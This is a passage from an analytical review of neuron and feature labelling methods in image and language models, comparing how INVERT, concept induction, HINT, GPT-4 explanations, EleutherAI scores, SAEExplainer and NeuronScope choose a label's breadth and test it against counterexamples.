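Neuron 88 sits just before the output layer of the image classifier ResNet18. Bykov and colleagues labelled it three times, allowing up to three concepts per formula and changing the minimum concept size each time.

| Minimum concept size | Label | Pictures covered | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest setting | recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck | 150 (0.3%) | 0.96 |
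| 0.5% | (recreational vehicle OR truck) AND NOT pickup | 350 (0.7%) | 0.92 |
| 1% | (public transport OR motor vehicle) AND NOT car | 800 (1.6%) | 0.82 |

The narrowest label has the highest AUC, but it isn't necessarily the best description. Each picture under a label activates the neuron more than some share of the pictures outside the label, and the AUC is the average of these shares. The truck label adds 200 pictures to the 150 under the narrowest one, yet the AUC falls only from 0.96 to 0.92, so the added pictures must average about 0.90. Other trucks, which the narrowest label leaves out, therefore also activate this neuron more than most pictures do. The pictures that the motor-vehicle label adds average only about 0.75.

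INVERT tends to choose narrow labels when the user sets no minimum breadth, because joining two classes with OR roughly averages their scores, and an average can't exceed the better of the two. The only gain comes from removing the second class from the comparison pictures, and that gain is tiny when the class makes up 0.1% of the collection.

Bykov and colleagues found this pattern in 50 random neurons from each of four image models. With no minimum size, the best label was usually a single class. Raising the minimum gave broader labels with a lower AUC, and allowing longer formulas recovered part of the lost AUC. They call this the simplicity-precision tradeoff, using "precision" to mean a high AUC rather than the fraction defined earlier.

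The method doesn't determine whether α should be 0, 0.5% or 1%, so the breadth of a label depends partly on the value the user picks. When Bykov and colleagues labelled a whole layer of ResNet18, they chose 0.2%, which rules out every label that covers only one class.

### Why significance tests do not settle it

INVERT also reports a p-value for each label. The AUC is equivalent to the statistic of the Mann–Whitney U test, which here checks whether the neuron's activations on pictures with and without the concept come from the same distribution. For neuron 592 of a vision transformer (another type of image model), Bykov and colleagues compared a deliberately poor label with several INVERT labels of increasing breadth. The poor label was not statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.35, while every INVERT label was, with p below 0.005.

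The test can reject a label unrelated to the neuron, but the labels in a nested series are usually all relevant. If a neuron fires on trucks, its average activation is higher on pictures of trucks than on other pictures, and also higher on pictures of motor vehicles than on other pictures.

Choosing the label with the smallest p-value would not help either, because p-values also depend on the number of pictures. If the neuron had no relation to the concept, the AUC would vary around 0.5 with a standard error of

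√((n₁ + n₂ + 1) ÷ (12 × n₁ × n₂))

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of pictures with and without the concept. For neuron 88, the narrowest label is about 19 standard errors above 0.5, the truck label 27 and the motor-vehicle label 31. The label with the lowest AUC is thus the most significant, simply because it covers the most pictures.

INVERT weakens the test further by searching 1,473 concepts and reporting the one with the best score. For a neuron unrelated to any of them, about 74 would pass by chance at the usual 0.05 level.

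### What a logical formula adds

Formulas can describe levels of generality for which the hierarchy has no word. WordNet has a class for trucks but probably none for trucks other than pickups. We can also check the clause "AND NOT pickup", because the collection contains pictures of pickups. By contrast, a reader can't tell from the list "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck" how the neuron responds to other trucks.

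Some clauses in a label have no evidence behind them. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, give the example "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". The collection has no pictures of ball pits in dining rooms, but a reader could take this label to mean that the neuron ignores them. The formula "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit" has the same IoU and doesn't imply this.

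Beam search can also miss the best formula, because it never revisits an early choice. La Rosa and Gilpin developed a search guaranteed to find the formula with the highest IoU, and compared the two methods on three image models. When concepts could overlap, beam search returned a different formula from the optimal search for 9% of neurons in ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet. The gain in fit was small. In ResNet, for example, the average IoU rose from 0.073 to 0.077 where the formulas differed. The wording often changed much more than the fit, so two quite different formulas may describe a neuron almost equally well.

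Longer formulas always score higher on the data used to find them. La Rosa and Gilpin note that with no limit on length, the highest possible IoU would approach 1. Such a formula would in effect list the places where the neuron fired, much like the smallest possible set in Xu and Tenenbaum's model of word learning. Researchers usually stop at three concepts, mainly to keep labels readable.

AUC has a similar weakness when concepts overlap. Bykov and colleagues ran INVERT on scene pictures that each have many labels. For one layer of ResNet18, the average AUC rose from 0.90 with one concept to 0.997 with two, while the average IoU fell from 0.006 to 0.002. A likely reason is that joining two concepts with AND can pick out a few pictures that all activate the neuron strongly. Bykov and colleagues attribute part of the mismatch to IoU. One neuron was labelled "car" using IoU and "ocean" using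 AUC, and the nine pictures that activated it most strongly included several of the ocean, even though "ocean" had an IoU of 0.

### Two million classes from Wikipedia

In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) used about two million classes from Wikipedia, whereas ImageNet's hierarchy has fewer than 1,500 concepts. They trained an image model to recognise ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms, highways and skyscrapers, and labelled the 64 neurons in a layer near its output. Their pictures came from ADE20K, which lists the objects in each picture.

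For each neuron, the researchers used pictures that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum as positive examples, and those that activated it to at most 20% as negative examples. A program then searched for a class, or several classes joined by AND, that included the positive examples and excluded the negative ones. This technique is called concept induction. The search did not use pictures between 20% and 80%, although weaker activations often reveal that a label is too narrow.

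The program ranked labels by a measure that Dalal and colleagues call "coverage":

"coverage" = (positive examples included + negative examples excluded) ÷ all examples

This measure is accuracy, not coverage as defined earlier, and accuracy can be high for a rare feature even when the label is poor. Every label the program chose scored above 0.96. For neuron 1, the unrelated labels "cross walk" and "bushes" scored 0.994 and 0.993.

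Dalal and colleagues therefore treated the labels as hypotheses and tested them on new pictures. They searched Google Images for each label, ran the results through the model and counted how many activated the neuron. They confirmed a label if at least 80% did, whatever the rate for pictures found with the other labels. (The paper describes these as activations above 80% of the neuron's maximum, but its own averages are too low for that. Later papers from the same group give the same figures for any activation above zero.)

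| Neuron | Label | Accuracy in the search | Fires on pictures of the label | Fires on other pictures | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cross walk | 0.994 | 89% | 29% | Yes |
| 43 | central reservation | 0.986 | 96% | 85% | Yes |
| 41 | open fireplace AND coffee table | 0.992 | 89% | 16% | Yes |
| 23 | fire escape | 0.996 | 61% | 18% | No |
| 28 | flooring AND fluorescent tube | 1.000 | 38% | 33% | No |
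| 58 | plank AND casserole | 0.998 | 4% | 4% | No |

Testing on new pictures exposed bad labels such as "plank AND casserole", which had looked nearly perfect in the search. But the 80% rule doesn't account for how often a neuron fires on other pictures. It therefore accepts "central reservation" (the strip between the two sides of a main road) for a neuron that also fires on 85% of other pictures, and rejects "fire escape" for neuron 23, which is more than three times as likely to fire on a fire escape as on something else.

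In the terms defined earlier, the rule checks a label's precision and ignores its coverage. Suppose 5% of the pictures in some collection show a central reservation. At the rates in the table, only about 6% of the pictures that make neuron 43 fire would show one, so the label is far too narrow. For "cross walk" at the same frequency, the figure would be about 14%, so most of the pictures that make neuron 1 fire would still not show one.

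Dalal and colleagues also ran a Mann–Whitney test on pictures they had held back. Of the 20 neurons with confirmed labels, 19 passed, including neuron 43. Its average activation was 7.4 on central reservations and 3.7 on other pictures, so it does respond more strongly to central reservations, even though it fires on almost everything.

In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) compared concept induction with two other sources of labels. Concept induction produced 19 different confirmed labels. GPT-4, working from lists of the objects in the pictures, produced 14. CLIP-Dissect, which matches pictures to the 20,000 most common English words, produced 5. All three counts use the 80% rule, so they don't show which source gives the best-fitting labels.

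### The later error analysis

Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, returned to the problem of neurons that fire on too many pictures outside their labels. They measured how often this happens at four thresholds, each set as a share of the neuron's maximum activation. They then repeated the measurement on 1,050 ADE20K pictures, for which paid raters had filled in missing labels.

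| Label and pictures | Any activation | Above 20% | Above 40% | Above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross walk, Google Images | 28.2% | 6.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Cross walk, ADE20K | 21.5% | 16.4% | 9.8% | 2.9% |
| Central reservation, Google Images | 85.0% | 58.0% | 19.7% | 2.9% |
| Central reservation, ADE20K | 44.9% | 34.3% | 14.9% | 3.8% |

A higher threshold removes most of the unwanted activations, so "central reservation" may be a reasonable label for neuron 43's strongest responses. It is less clear how many pictures of the label the higher threshold misses, because the published table gives the rate for those pictures only at the lowest threshold. Dalal and colleagues conclude that the error rates from Google Images generally hold or improve on ADE20K, but for "cross walk", the rate above 40% of the maximum activation is more than six times as high on ADE20K.

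Dalal and colleagues also treat these rates as the chance that a detection is wrong, which is a different quantity. Neuron 62, labelled "buffet", exceeds 20% of its maximum on 12.4% of pictures without a buffet, and they infer that at most about 12.4% of detections at this level are wrong. But if 20 of 1,000 pictures show a buffet and the neuron detects all of them, it would also respond to about 121 of the other 980, so about 86% of its detections would be wrong.

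The analysis includes a second label for neuron 43, "mountain", which also passes the 80% rule because the neuron fires on 99% of mountain pictures. But the neuron fires on 89% of other pictures too, and a neuron that fires on nearly everything would pass with almost any label.

Combining neurons worked better than relabelling them. Neurons 22, 54 and 63 all have labels that include "skyscraper", but each fires on 52% to 70% of pictures without one. All three fire together on 95% of skyscraper pictures and only 29% of others. This fits the idea of superposition, in which a concept is represented by a combination of neurons. If so, a label for any one of the three would fit badly at every level of the hierarchy.

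### HINT: scoring every level at once

INVERT and concept induction both end with one label per neuron. Wang, Lee and Qi (2022), in *HINT*, avoid this choice by measuring how much each neuron contributes to every concept in the hierarchy. Their method has three steps:

1. For each concept, find the parts of the model's internal activity that matter most when it processes pictures of that concept.
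2. Train a simple classifier to tell these parts from those of other concepts and from the background.
3. Measure how much the classifier's output changes when it can use a particular neuron.

A neuron may be useful only in combination with others, so the last step uses Shapley values, a tool from game theory for dividing credit within a team. For neuron d and concept e, the score is

φ = average over regions r of | average over random groups S of (Lₑ(r, using S and d) − Lₑ(r, using S)) |

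where Lₑ is the classifier's confidence that region r belongs to concept e.

In one of the later convolutional layers of the image model VGG19, neuron 445 contributed most to "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", and also contributed to "canine". The model was trained only on specific classes such as "husky", so it had learned something useful for the broader classes without having labels for them. Neuron 199 contributed to "bird" and "mammal" but also to "car", and the classifier for birds responded to car wheels. No level of the hierarchy would provide a good label for that neuron, because the smallest class that includes both birds and cars also includes many other things.

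These profiles don't show how broadly a neuron responds. A neuron that fires only on dogs can score well on "animal" because it helps separate animals from plants. The formula also averages absolute values, so a neuron that lowers the classifier's confidence counts as much as one that raises it.

Wang and colleagues tested the scores by building classifiers from only the top-ranked neurons and using them to locate objects in pictures. In the model VGG16, the top 10% of neurons for "animal" located birds in 67% of pictures, and adding more neurons didn't help. In ResNet50, accuracy rose from 60% with the top 10% to 80% with the top 80%, which suggests that information about animals is spread over most of the layer. The test supports the ranking of neurons for a concept, but it doesn't show whether "animal" or "canine" describes a given neuron better.

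### Concepts that are not on the list

A fixed set of concepts limits all these methods. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that HINT can't handle concepts outside its hierarchy and works poorly for those below its bottom level. When the right concept is missing, the method usually still gives the neuron the best label available, which can look convincing.

Bykov and colleagues used INVERT to label neuron 154 of ResNet18, and it returned "African chameleon". Earlier work had found that ImageNet models respond to Chinese watermarks, so the team added 50 pictures with Chinese text and 50 with Latin text. The label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. The neuron is one of the three with the strongest connections to the output for "carton". With the original label, an auditor would have seen an odd link between cartons and chameleons and might not have guessed that the model relied on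 watermarks.

Open-vocabulary methods try to remove the limit by allowing any text as a label, not just fixed labels or formulas built from them (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024). *CoSy*, the paper that describes them this way, proposes testing such labels by generating pictures from the text and comparing the neuron's activations on them with those on ordinary pictures. On output neurons of ResNet18, correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 and random ones 0.47. However, random labels are easy to reject, and a slightly too narrow label would also do well, as in other tests on generated inputs.

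La Rosa and Gilpin combine an open vocabulary with logical formulas. The user writes one or more lists of concepts, for example one of bird species and colours and another of body parts. For each list, a segmentation model goes through the pictures and assigns each pixel to a concept. A beam search then looks for the formula with the highest IoU across all the lists, so the fit to the neuron determines the level of detail.

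They tried this on a model that classifies bird species. For comparison, they used a segmentation model with a fixed vocabulary, which often produced labels such as "bird" and "animal". Two of their measures correspond to coverage and precision, counted in pixels. For the strongest activations, the averages were:

| Vocabulary | Coverage | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 67% | 3% | 0.03 |
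| Open | 19% | 13% | 0.08 |

"Bird" covers most of what activates these neurons, but in a collection of bird pictures the label barely helps predict when they fire. The open vocabulary gave more specific labels that fit better overall, though their IoU was still low, at 0.08.

When 100 participants rated the labels from 1 to 5, the broad labels from the fixed vocabulary scored 3.8 for whether their concepts appeared in the activated regions, compared with 3.3 for labels from the open vocabulary. The two scored nearly the same on whether the level of detail was right. The broad labels did clearly worse only on whether the concepts helped with telling birds apart, scoring 2.6 compared with 4.3.

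The choice of level can also depend on who or what labels the pictures. La Rosa and Gilpin labelled the neurons of a scene classifier twice, once with outlines drawn by people and once with outlines from the segmentation model. For the strongest activations, only 56% of the concepts in the labels matched. In one case, "CD player" became "video player", although both probably refer to the same kind of box. Differences in level of detail affected about 12% of all concepts. WordNet supplied a suitable broader term for only a third of these, and it has no useful common term for some obvious pairs, such as "cushion" and "pillow".

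Even with an open vocabulary, someone has to think of the right word. One neuron in the scene classifier appeared to respond to shop windows, but the list contained no such concept, so the search returned "trade name". La Rosa and Gilpin noticed the mismatch by looking at the pictures, added the missing concepts and got a label with a higher IoU. A wrong guess does little harm, because the search ignores a new concept that fits worse than the old ones. The method still can't label visual patterns without a common name, since current segmentation models can't reliably mark them even when a user tries to describe them.

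## Explanations written by language models, tested against counterexamples

A language model can label a neuron without being given a list or hierarchy of concepts. It can describe the same neuron with "towns", "American college towns" or "Rolla, Missouri", so the breadth of the final label depends largely on how researchers test it.

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe about 300,000 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL, based on texts that strongly activated them. To score a description, they had GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activations on ten texts, five with very high activations and five chosen at random. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. About 1,700 neurons, or 0.6%, scored at least 0.8.

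### An audit of the best-rated descriptions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked 300 of these 1,700 descriptions. They treated each one as a claim that the neuron fires on everything it covers and on nothing else, and tested the two parts of the claim separately:

- To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each one in a sentence. They then counted how often the neuron fired on them.
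- To measure coverage, they searched a large collection of text for words on which the neuron fired, and had GPT-3.5 judge which of these fit the description.

The average precision was 0.64 and the average coverage 0.50, which gives an F1-score of 0.56. The neurons didn't fire on about a third of the phrases that fit their descriptions, and half of the words on which they did fire fell outside the descriptions. Many labels had both faults:

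| Description | Fires on | Doesn't fire on | Also fires in a sentence about |
|---|---|---|---|
| days of the week | Wednesday | Thursday | Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence |
| years, specifically four-digit years | 1959 | 2003 | revamping a website |
| reflexive pronouns related to people or entities | themselves | herself | twisting a doorknob |
| names related to mathematicians, scientists and artists | Einstein | Stephen Hawking | a software engineer |

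The coverage test was strict because it counted any activation above zero as firing, while GPT-4 had written the descriptions from much stronger activations. A higher threshold would probably improve coverage, but it could only lower precision, since the feature would count as firing on fewer of the phrases that fit its description.

The original scores did not predict these errors. Among the 300 descriptions, the correlation between GPT-4's score and the F1-score was −0.1. GPT-4 had scored all 300 at 0.8 or more, and such a narrow range can hide a relationship, but a researcher could not have used these scores to pick out the most accurate descriptions.

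Huang and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the small random sample, which rarely contains a counterexample to a broad label. If a neuron fires only on "2000" but is labeled "years 2000 and 2001", five random texts will almost never include "2001", while about half of the phrases GPT-3.5 writes to fit the label will.

Some labels in the audit were also too vague to determine how broad they were. GPT-4 described one neuron as responding to "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not include question marks. More than 30% of the 300,000 descriptions contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". This could mean pizza toppings, all Italian food or both. Huang and colleagues left ambiguous sentences out of their tests, which probably made vague descriptions look better than they were. They suggest writing explanations in a formal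 language instead, such as a programming language.

### Changing a neuron's activation

A description can predict when a neuron fires even if the model doesn't use that neuron. Huang and colleagues therefore added a test that intervenes on the model. In their illustration, the model processes "The year after 2023 is", but the researchers replace a neuron's activation with the value it has for "The year after 2000 is". The model should then answer 2001 if it relies on that neuron for the year in this task, and 2024 if it doesn't.

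The researchers chose four concepts (numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations) that account for about 80,000 of the descriptions. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb into the past tense and naming a country's capital. For each task, they ranked the neurons in three ways: by their descriptions, by how closely their activations followed the concept, and at random. They then replaced the activations of a growing share of the top-ranked neurons.

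Neurons chosen by description changed the answer about as often as random ones, except for numbers, where they did better. Neurons chosen by their activations did far better on every task, so the model contained neurons that mattered, but the descriptions failed to identify them. Huang and colleagues also found no task in which changing a single neuron altered the answer, so part of the problem may be that one neuron is too small a unit, however it is described.

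This test provides little evidence about how broad a description should be. The researchers grouped "numbers, particularly two-digit numbers" with all the other descriptions about numbers, so the results can't show which description in the group best fits a given neuron.

Changing a single sparse autoencoder feature can have a clear effect. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used the model's weights to find the words each feature makes more likely. For example, one feature in Gemma-2-9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "cold". Under the thresholds they chose, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma models promoted a coherent group of words. They then set such features to zero, one at a time, on the text that activated each most. In 88% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model and layer, this changed the associated word's score more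 than zeroing a feature of similar strength that promoted no coherent group of words.

An effect like this was likely, because Liu and Deng had selected these features for what their weights promote. A list of promoted words also describes a feature's effect on the output, which can differ from what makes it fire. In 2024, EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, described a feature in a small language model that fires on assorted function words and punctuation marks but promotes "her", "she" and "herself". No class of inputs, broad or narrow, would make a good label for it. EleutherAI's later paper, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adds an intervention-based score that finds explanations for features that other scores miss.

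### A feature for "stop"

In another of EleutherAI's examples of over-broad and over-narrow labels, a feature fires on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow.

Suppose that 1,000 texts in a collection of a million contain "stop" once. It follows "don't" in 60 of them, "won't" in 40 and another negation, such as "can't", in 50. The candidate labels then have these values:

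| Label | Texts covered | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 1,000 | 100% | 10% |
| "stop" after any negation | 150 | 100% | 67% |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| "stop" after "don't" | 60 | 60% | 100% |

In EleutherAI's detection test, a language model judges 50 activating texts, five from each tenth of the activation range, and 20 random texts on which the feature doesn't fire. The narrowest label clearly fails because it leaves out about 20 of the activating texts. The label "stop" covers all 50, and the chance that any of the 20 random texts contains "stop" is only about 2%. The chance of a counterexample to "'stop' after any negation" is about 0.1%. A perfect judge would therefore almost always give both broad labels full marks.

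A generation score measures whether texts that a language model writes to fit a label activate the feature. Sentences such as "The bus will stop here" would probably show that the label "stop" is too broad, but the narrowest label would pass. When EleutherAI tested 300 labels with ten texts each, the texts for a significant fraction of the labels didn't activate the feature. EleutherAI couldn't tell whether these labels left out important context or the model had written poor examples.

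### Finding near-miss counterexamples

A good counterexample for the label "stop" contains that word without making the feature fire. EleutherAI looked for such texts among those that activate neighbouring features. A large dictionary often contains several features for closely related things, and their directions tend to be similar. If a neighbouring feature fires on "stop" in traffic signs, the texts that activate it are natural counterexamples. The first version of this method didn't fully account for texts on which both features fire, which aren't counterexamples.

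*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* removes those texts by keeping only ones on which the original feature doesn't fire. For randomly chosen features in Llama-3.1-8B, a judge given only the description rated an activating text above a random negative 82% of the time, but above a near-miss negative only 68% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the judge lost almost half of its advantage over guessing when the negatives were near misses. Across all eight models tested, the rate for randomly chosen features was 4 to 16 percentage points lower with near-miss negatives than with random ones.

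In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) argue that automatic explanations tend to be too broad and ignore the possibility that a feature responds to several things. They developed an evaluation and a method of writing labels to address this. They use similarity to find sentences that are close to the activating ones but don't activate the feature, and use these in place of random negatives. They report that these close negatives are better at disproving explanations and expose biases in existing methods.

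The usefulness of the counterexamples a search finds depends on how it measures similarity. For the "stop" feature, a search for sentences with a similar meaning might return "Please don't halt the work". This sentence doesn't activate the feature, but it also lacks the word "stop", so it can't help distinguish between the four labels in the table. A search for shared words would be more likely to find "The bus will stop here". Matching on meaning would probably work better for a feature about an abstract topic.

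A label may score lower on close negatives because it is too broad, or because the judge makes more mistakes on hard cases. EleutherAI found an example of judge error in a related test called fuzzing, in which the judge decides whether the words marked in a text are the ones that activate the feature. The judge failed to recognise wrongly marked texts, even though the researchers had picked the wrong words at random. Checking some close negatives by hand would show whether the label or the judge is at fault.

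### Rewriting a label that fails

A counterexample can also help correct a label. If the feature doesn't fire on "The bus will stop here", the explainer can add the missing context and try again. Ma and colleagues organise these revisions as a tree, in which each explanation can lead to several revised versions. They also split an explanation into components. For the "stop" feature, one component could cover "stop" after "don't" and another "stop" after "won't". This avoids a vague or complicated sentence that covers both, and each component can be right or wrong separately. Both the tree and the components improved the quality of explanations in their experiments.

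Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach with SAGE, a system of language model agents. It proposes several explanations for a feature, designs experiments to test them and revises them based on the results.

*SAEExplainer* uses test results to train the explainer itself. The explainer is a language model that receives a feature's direction and writes a description of it. It first learns from existing labels on Neuronpedia, and training then proceeds as follows:

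1. The explainer writes six candidate labels for a feature.
2. Another language model writes four short texts to fit each label.
3. Each label's score is the feature's highest activation on its four texts.
4. Training makes the best label more likely and a weaker one less likely. The weaker label is usually the best of those that scored at least 15% lower, so it tends to be a plausible mistake.
5. The improved explainer goes through the same process once more.

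The paper follows two features through these stages. The last column gives the share of ten newly written texts that activated the feature to more than half of its recorded maximum.

| Stage | Label | Texts that activate the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | naval ships and their specifications | 0% |
| First round | shipbuilding and naval history, particularly ship classes and their fates | 80% |
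| Second round | shipbuilding and commissioning, particularly for Royal Navy ships, including their cancellation and fate | 100% |
| Before feedback | HTML tags and their attributes | 0% |
| First round | HTML tags, specifically the opening tag for a table footnote | 0% |
| Second round | HTML tags for superscript, specifically the opening and closing tags | 100% |

The HTML feature shows that making a label narrower isn't enough. "Table footnote" is more specific than "HTML tags", but it describes the wrong part of the class. An explainer that only narrowed "table footnote" further might never reach "superscript". With a tree of revisions, the explainer can return to the broader label and try again.

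The last label for the ship feature may be too narrow. All ten texts written to fit the label activated the feature, so the label's precision is high. But these texts don't test how the feature responds to French or American ships.

The feature first labeled "web development" turned out to be specific to the Dart programming language. A text about an HTML template, written for the old label, gave an activation of 0, while one written for the new label gave 135.5, well above the recorded maximum of 80.6. Because the second text combines the library "dart:core", the Flutter framework and the Dart terms "Zone", "async" and "Future", it doesn't show whether the feature fires on any Dart code or only on some of these terms.

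The example of "Hates" in film titles is similar. A text written from the new label contained three invented titles, including "The Dog Hates Mondays" and "She Hates Paris", and produced an activation of 12.4, compared with a recorded maximum of 3.0. A text full of other third-person singular verbs gave 0, which is good evidence against the old label, "third-person singular verbs". This doesn't show that film titles matter. A sentence such as "My brother Hates Mondays", which keeps the capital letter but doesn't mention a film, would help to separate "the word 'Hates'" from "'Hates' in film titles". A serious film title containing "Hates" could test the new label's mention of "provocative or humorous themes".

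### One broad concept or several narrow ones

Revising one label may never work if the neuron responds to several unrelated things. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, therefore look for several labels from the start. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model writes several rough explanations of the texts that activate a neuron most.
2. The same model, with different instructions, splits these into simple statements, such as "this neuron activates when it encounters the symbol '#'".
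3. A clustering program groups statements with similar meanings and keeps one from each group.
4. The language model then rewrites each remaining statement up to five times, with eight versions per round, and the method keeps the version that best predicts the neuron's activations.

The program groups statements about the texts, not the texts themselves, so an error in the rough explanations can carry through to the final labels. For neuron 8893 in the fifth layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the three rough explanations concerned calculation, the start of comments or lines of code, and faulty or incomplete code. They produced 16 simple statements and six final labels, none of which mentions calculation. One label mentions empty or oddly placed double curly braces, but the researchers appear to have used these braces to mark activating words, so the label may describe their own formatting.

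The other five labels overlap. For example, a "#" that starts a comment on a new line of Python code fits both "the '#' character marking the start of a comment in Python" and "the first character of a new line that begins a comment". Two groups of statements therefore don't necessarily represent two concepts.

Neuron 12085 is a clearer case. An earlier method described it as responding to the names of certain American cities, such as Corvallis, Pullman, Stillwater and Rolla, often near the name of a university. NeuronScope gave it three labels:

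- the word "Rolla"
- towns linked to notable institutions, events or characteristics
- any town or city in the world

These labels are nearly nested, like "Dalmatian", "dog" and "animal". They look more like three guesses at the breadth of one concept than three separate concepts. The names of different kinds of places would help to choose between them:

| Test input | "Rolla" | Towns linked to institutions | Any town |
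|---|---|---|---|
| Rolla | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| Pullman, home of Washington State University | Doesn't fire | Fires | Fires |
| A village with nothing notable | Doesn't fire | Doesn't fire | Fires |
| A river | Doesn't fire | Doesn't fire | Doesn't fire |

The earlier description already lists Pullman among the activating names, so "Rolla" alone is too narrow. The choice between the other two depends on how the neuron responds to ordinary towns and villages. If it fires on all of them but most strongly on Rolla, the best description is a single broad concept with a note about the difference in strength.

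When the narrow labels aren't nested, researchers can test inputs that fit a broader label but none of the narrow ones. The "stop" feature fires after "don't" and "won't", which might be two separate triggers or two examples of negation. Sentences such as "I can't stop" and "She didn't stop" contain negation but neither of those words. If the feature fires on most such sentences, one broad label is better, but if it fires on none, the label should list the two triggers.

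The answer can be less clear if the feature fires on some of these sentences. Adding a narrow label for each new trigger would always improve the fit, just as longer logical formulas do, but at some point the list would only repeat the examples. One of NeuronScope's labels for another neuron comes close to this, describing the neuron as responding to "combo" when the word refers to pairing "rabadon and void staff", two items from a video game.

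*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a language model to filter features and their reference labels. Its instructions tell the model to accept a comma-separated list only if the items describe one property. The model must also mark down vague labels, such as "terms" or "important words", and labels that give only the topic of the whole sentence. This removes some poor descriptions, but the model is given only activating examples, which can't show that a clearly worded label is too broad.

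NeuronScope found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 concepts per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. It's hard to say how many of these concepts are distinct. Liu and colleagues studied the 200 neurons in each layer that fired most often, which may respond to more things than most neurons do. Their main comparison uses the same groups with and without the final rewriting step, so it shows that rewriting improves the score but doesn't test whether several labels predict a neuron's activations better than one.

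### Explainers that fit their own test

An explainer that learns from a score may exploit the score's weaknesses. Rewriting labels raised NeuronScope's average score, a correlation between predicted and real activations, by 0.05 to 0.10. But the method selects the best of up to 40 versions using the same kind of score as in the reported results. If all 40 were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.03, the highest score would still be about 0.065 above the average. Scoring the chosen label on a fresh set of texts would remove this advantage.

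*SAEExplainer* has a related problem, because both its training and its main evaluation reward labels that lead to texts that strongly activate the feature. The researchers used different instructions for writing the texts in the two stages and evaluated the explainer on features it had not trained on. They also ran two tests that differ more from the training score.

The steering test raised the activation of a feature while the model wrote text. A judge then received a label and three sets of this text, one from the labelled feature and two from random features, and had to pick the set that fit the label. In the human test, three people each judged 50 features. For each feature, they read a label and two texts with similar meanings, and had to choose the text that activated the feature. The table gives the results for generated texts and steering in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, alongside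 the human results.

| Source of labels | Generated texts that activate the feature | Correct in steering test | Correct in human test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, default | 34% | 69% | 31.0 of 50 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-5 | 54% | 70% | 37.3 of 50 |
| Neuronpedia, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56% | 72% | 40.7 of 50 |
| SAEExplainer | 58% | 76% | 43.7 of 50 |

The improvement carries over to tests that the explainer had not trained on, so it can't come only from fitting the training score. The human test is especially useful because its wrong answers are near-miss counterexamples. With the default labels, people were right only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The advantage in steering did not hold in one layer of the larger model Gemma-2-27B, where the new labels did slightly worse than Claude's.

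None of these tests is good at catching labels that are too narrow. The human test always uses a strongly activating text as the right answer, and a label based on the strongest activations will usually fit it. In the steering test, a narrow label can still be the closest match among three sets of text. Another test in the paper compares texts written to fit the label with unrelated ones, which also can't show that the label leaves out part of the class.

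Direct evidence also suggests that the training score favours narrow labels. When the explainer could choose from ten candidates per feature instead of two, more of the generated texts activated the feature, but the steering results got worse. The researchers suggest that selecting for high activation narrows a label's meaning. A test on texts from the whole activation range, like the activating half of EleutherAI's detection test, would measure how much of the feature's behaviour the new labels leave out.

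Another partial safeguard is to use a different model as the judge. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, models from two developers, Qwen and Mistral, each tested the other's descriptions. This prevents a model from scoring its own descriptions higher because of their wording, although two models may share the same wording habits.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) scores features without a written explanation. It argues that the usual scores mix up how interpretable the feature is, how well the explainer describes it and how well the judge applies the explanation. Scoring without an explanation avoids the explainer's errors, but it can't show whether neuron 12085 responds to towns in general or only to college towns.

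## Labels drawn from the strongest activations: the Golden Gate Bridge and fifty Gemma features

Many automatic labels describe a feature's strongest activations, although most of its activations are much weaker. The inputs that activate a feature strongly often differ in content from those that activate it weakly, so a label can fit at a high firing threshold but be too narrow at a lower one.

Suppose a collection has 100 passages about the Golden Gate Bridge and 1,000 about other landmarks. A feature fires strongly on 90 of the bridge passages and weakly on the other 10. It also fires weakly on 300 of the passages about other landmarks, and on nothing else.

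| What counts as firing | Label | Coverage | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong activations only | Golden Gate Bridge | 100% | 90% | 0.90 |
| Strong activations only | landmark | 100% | 8% | 0.08 |
| Any activation | Golden Gate Bridge | 25% | 100% | 0.25 |
| Any activation | landmark | 100% | 36% | 0.36 |

"Golden Gate Bridge" is by far the better label for the feature's strong activations, but "landmark" fits better if weak activations count too. A comparison of the two labels is therefore incomplete unless it states an activation threshold.

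### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

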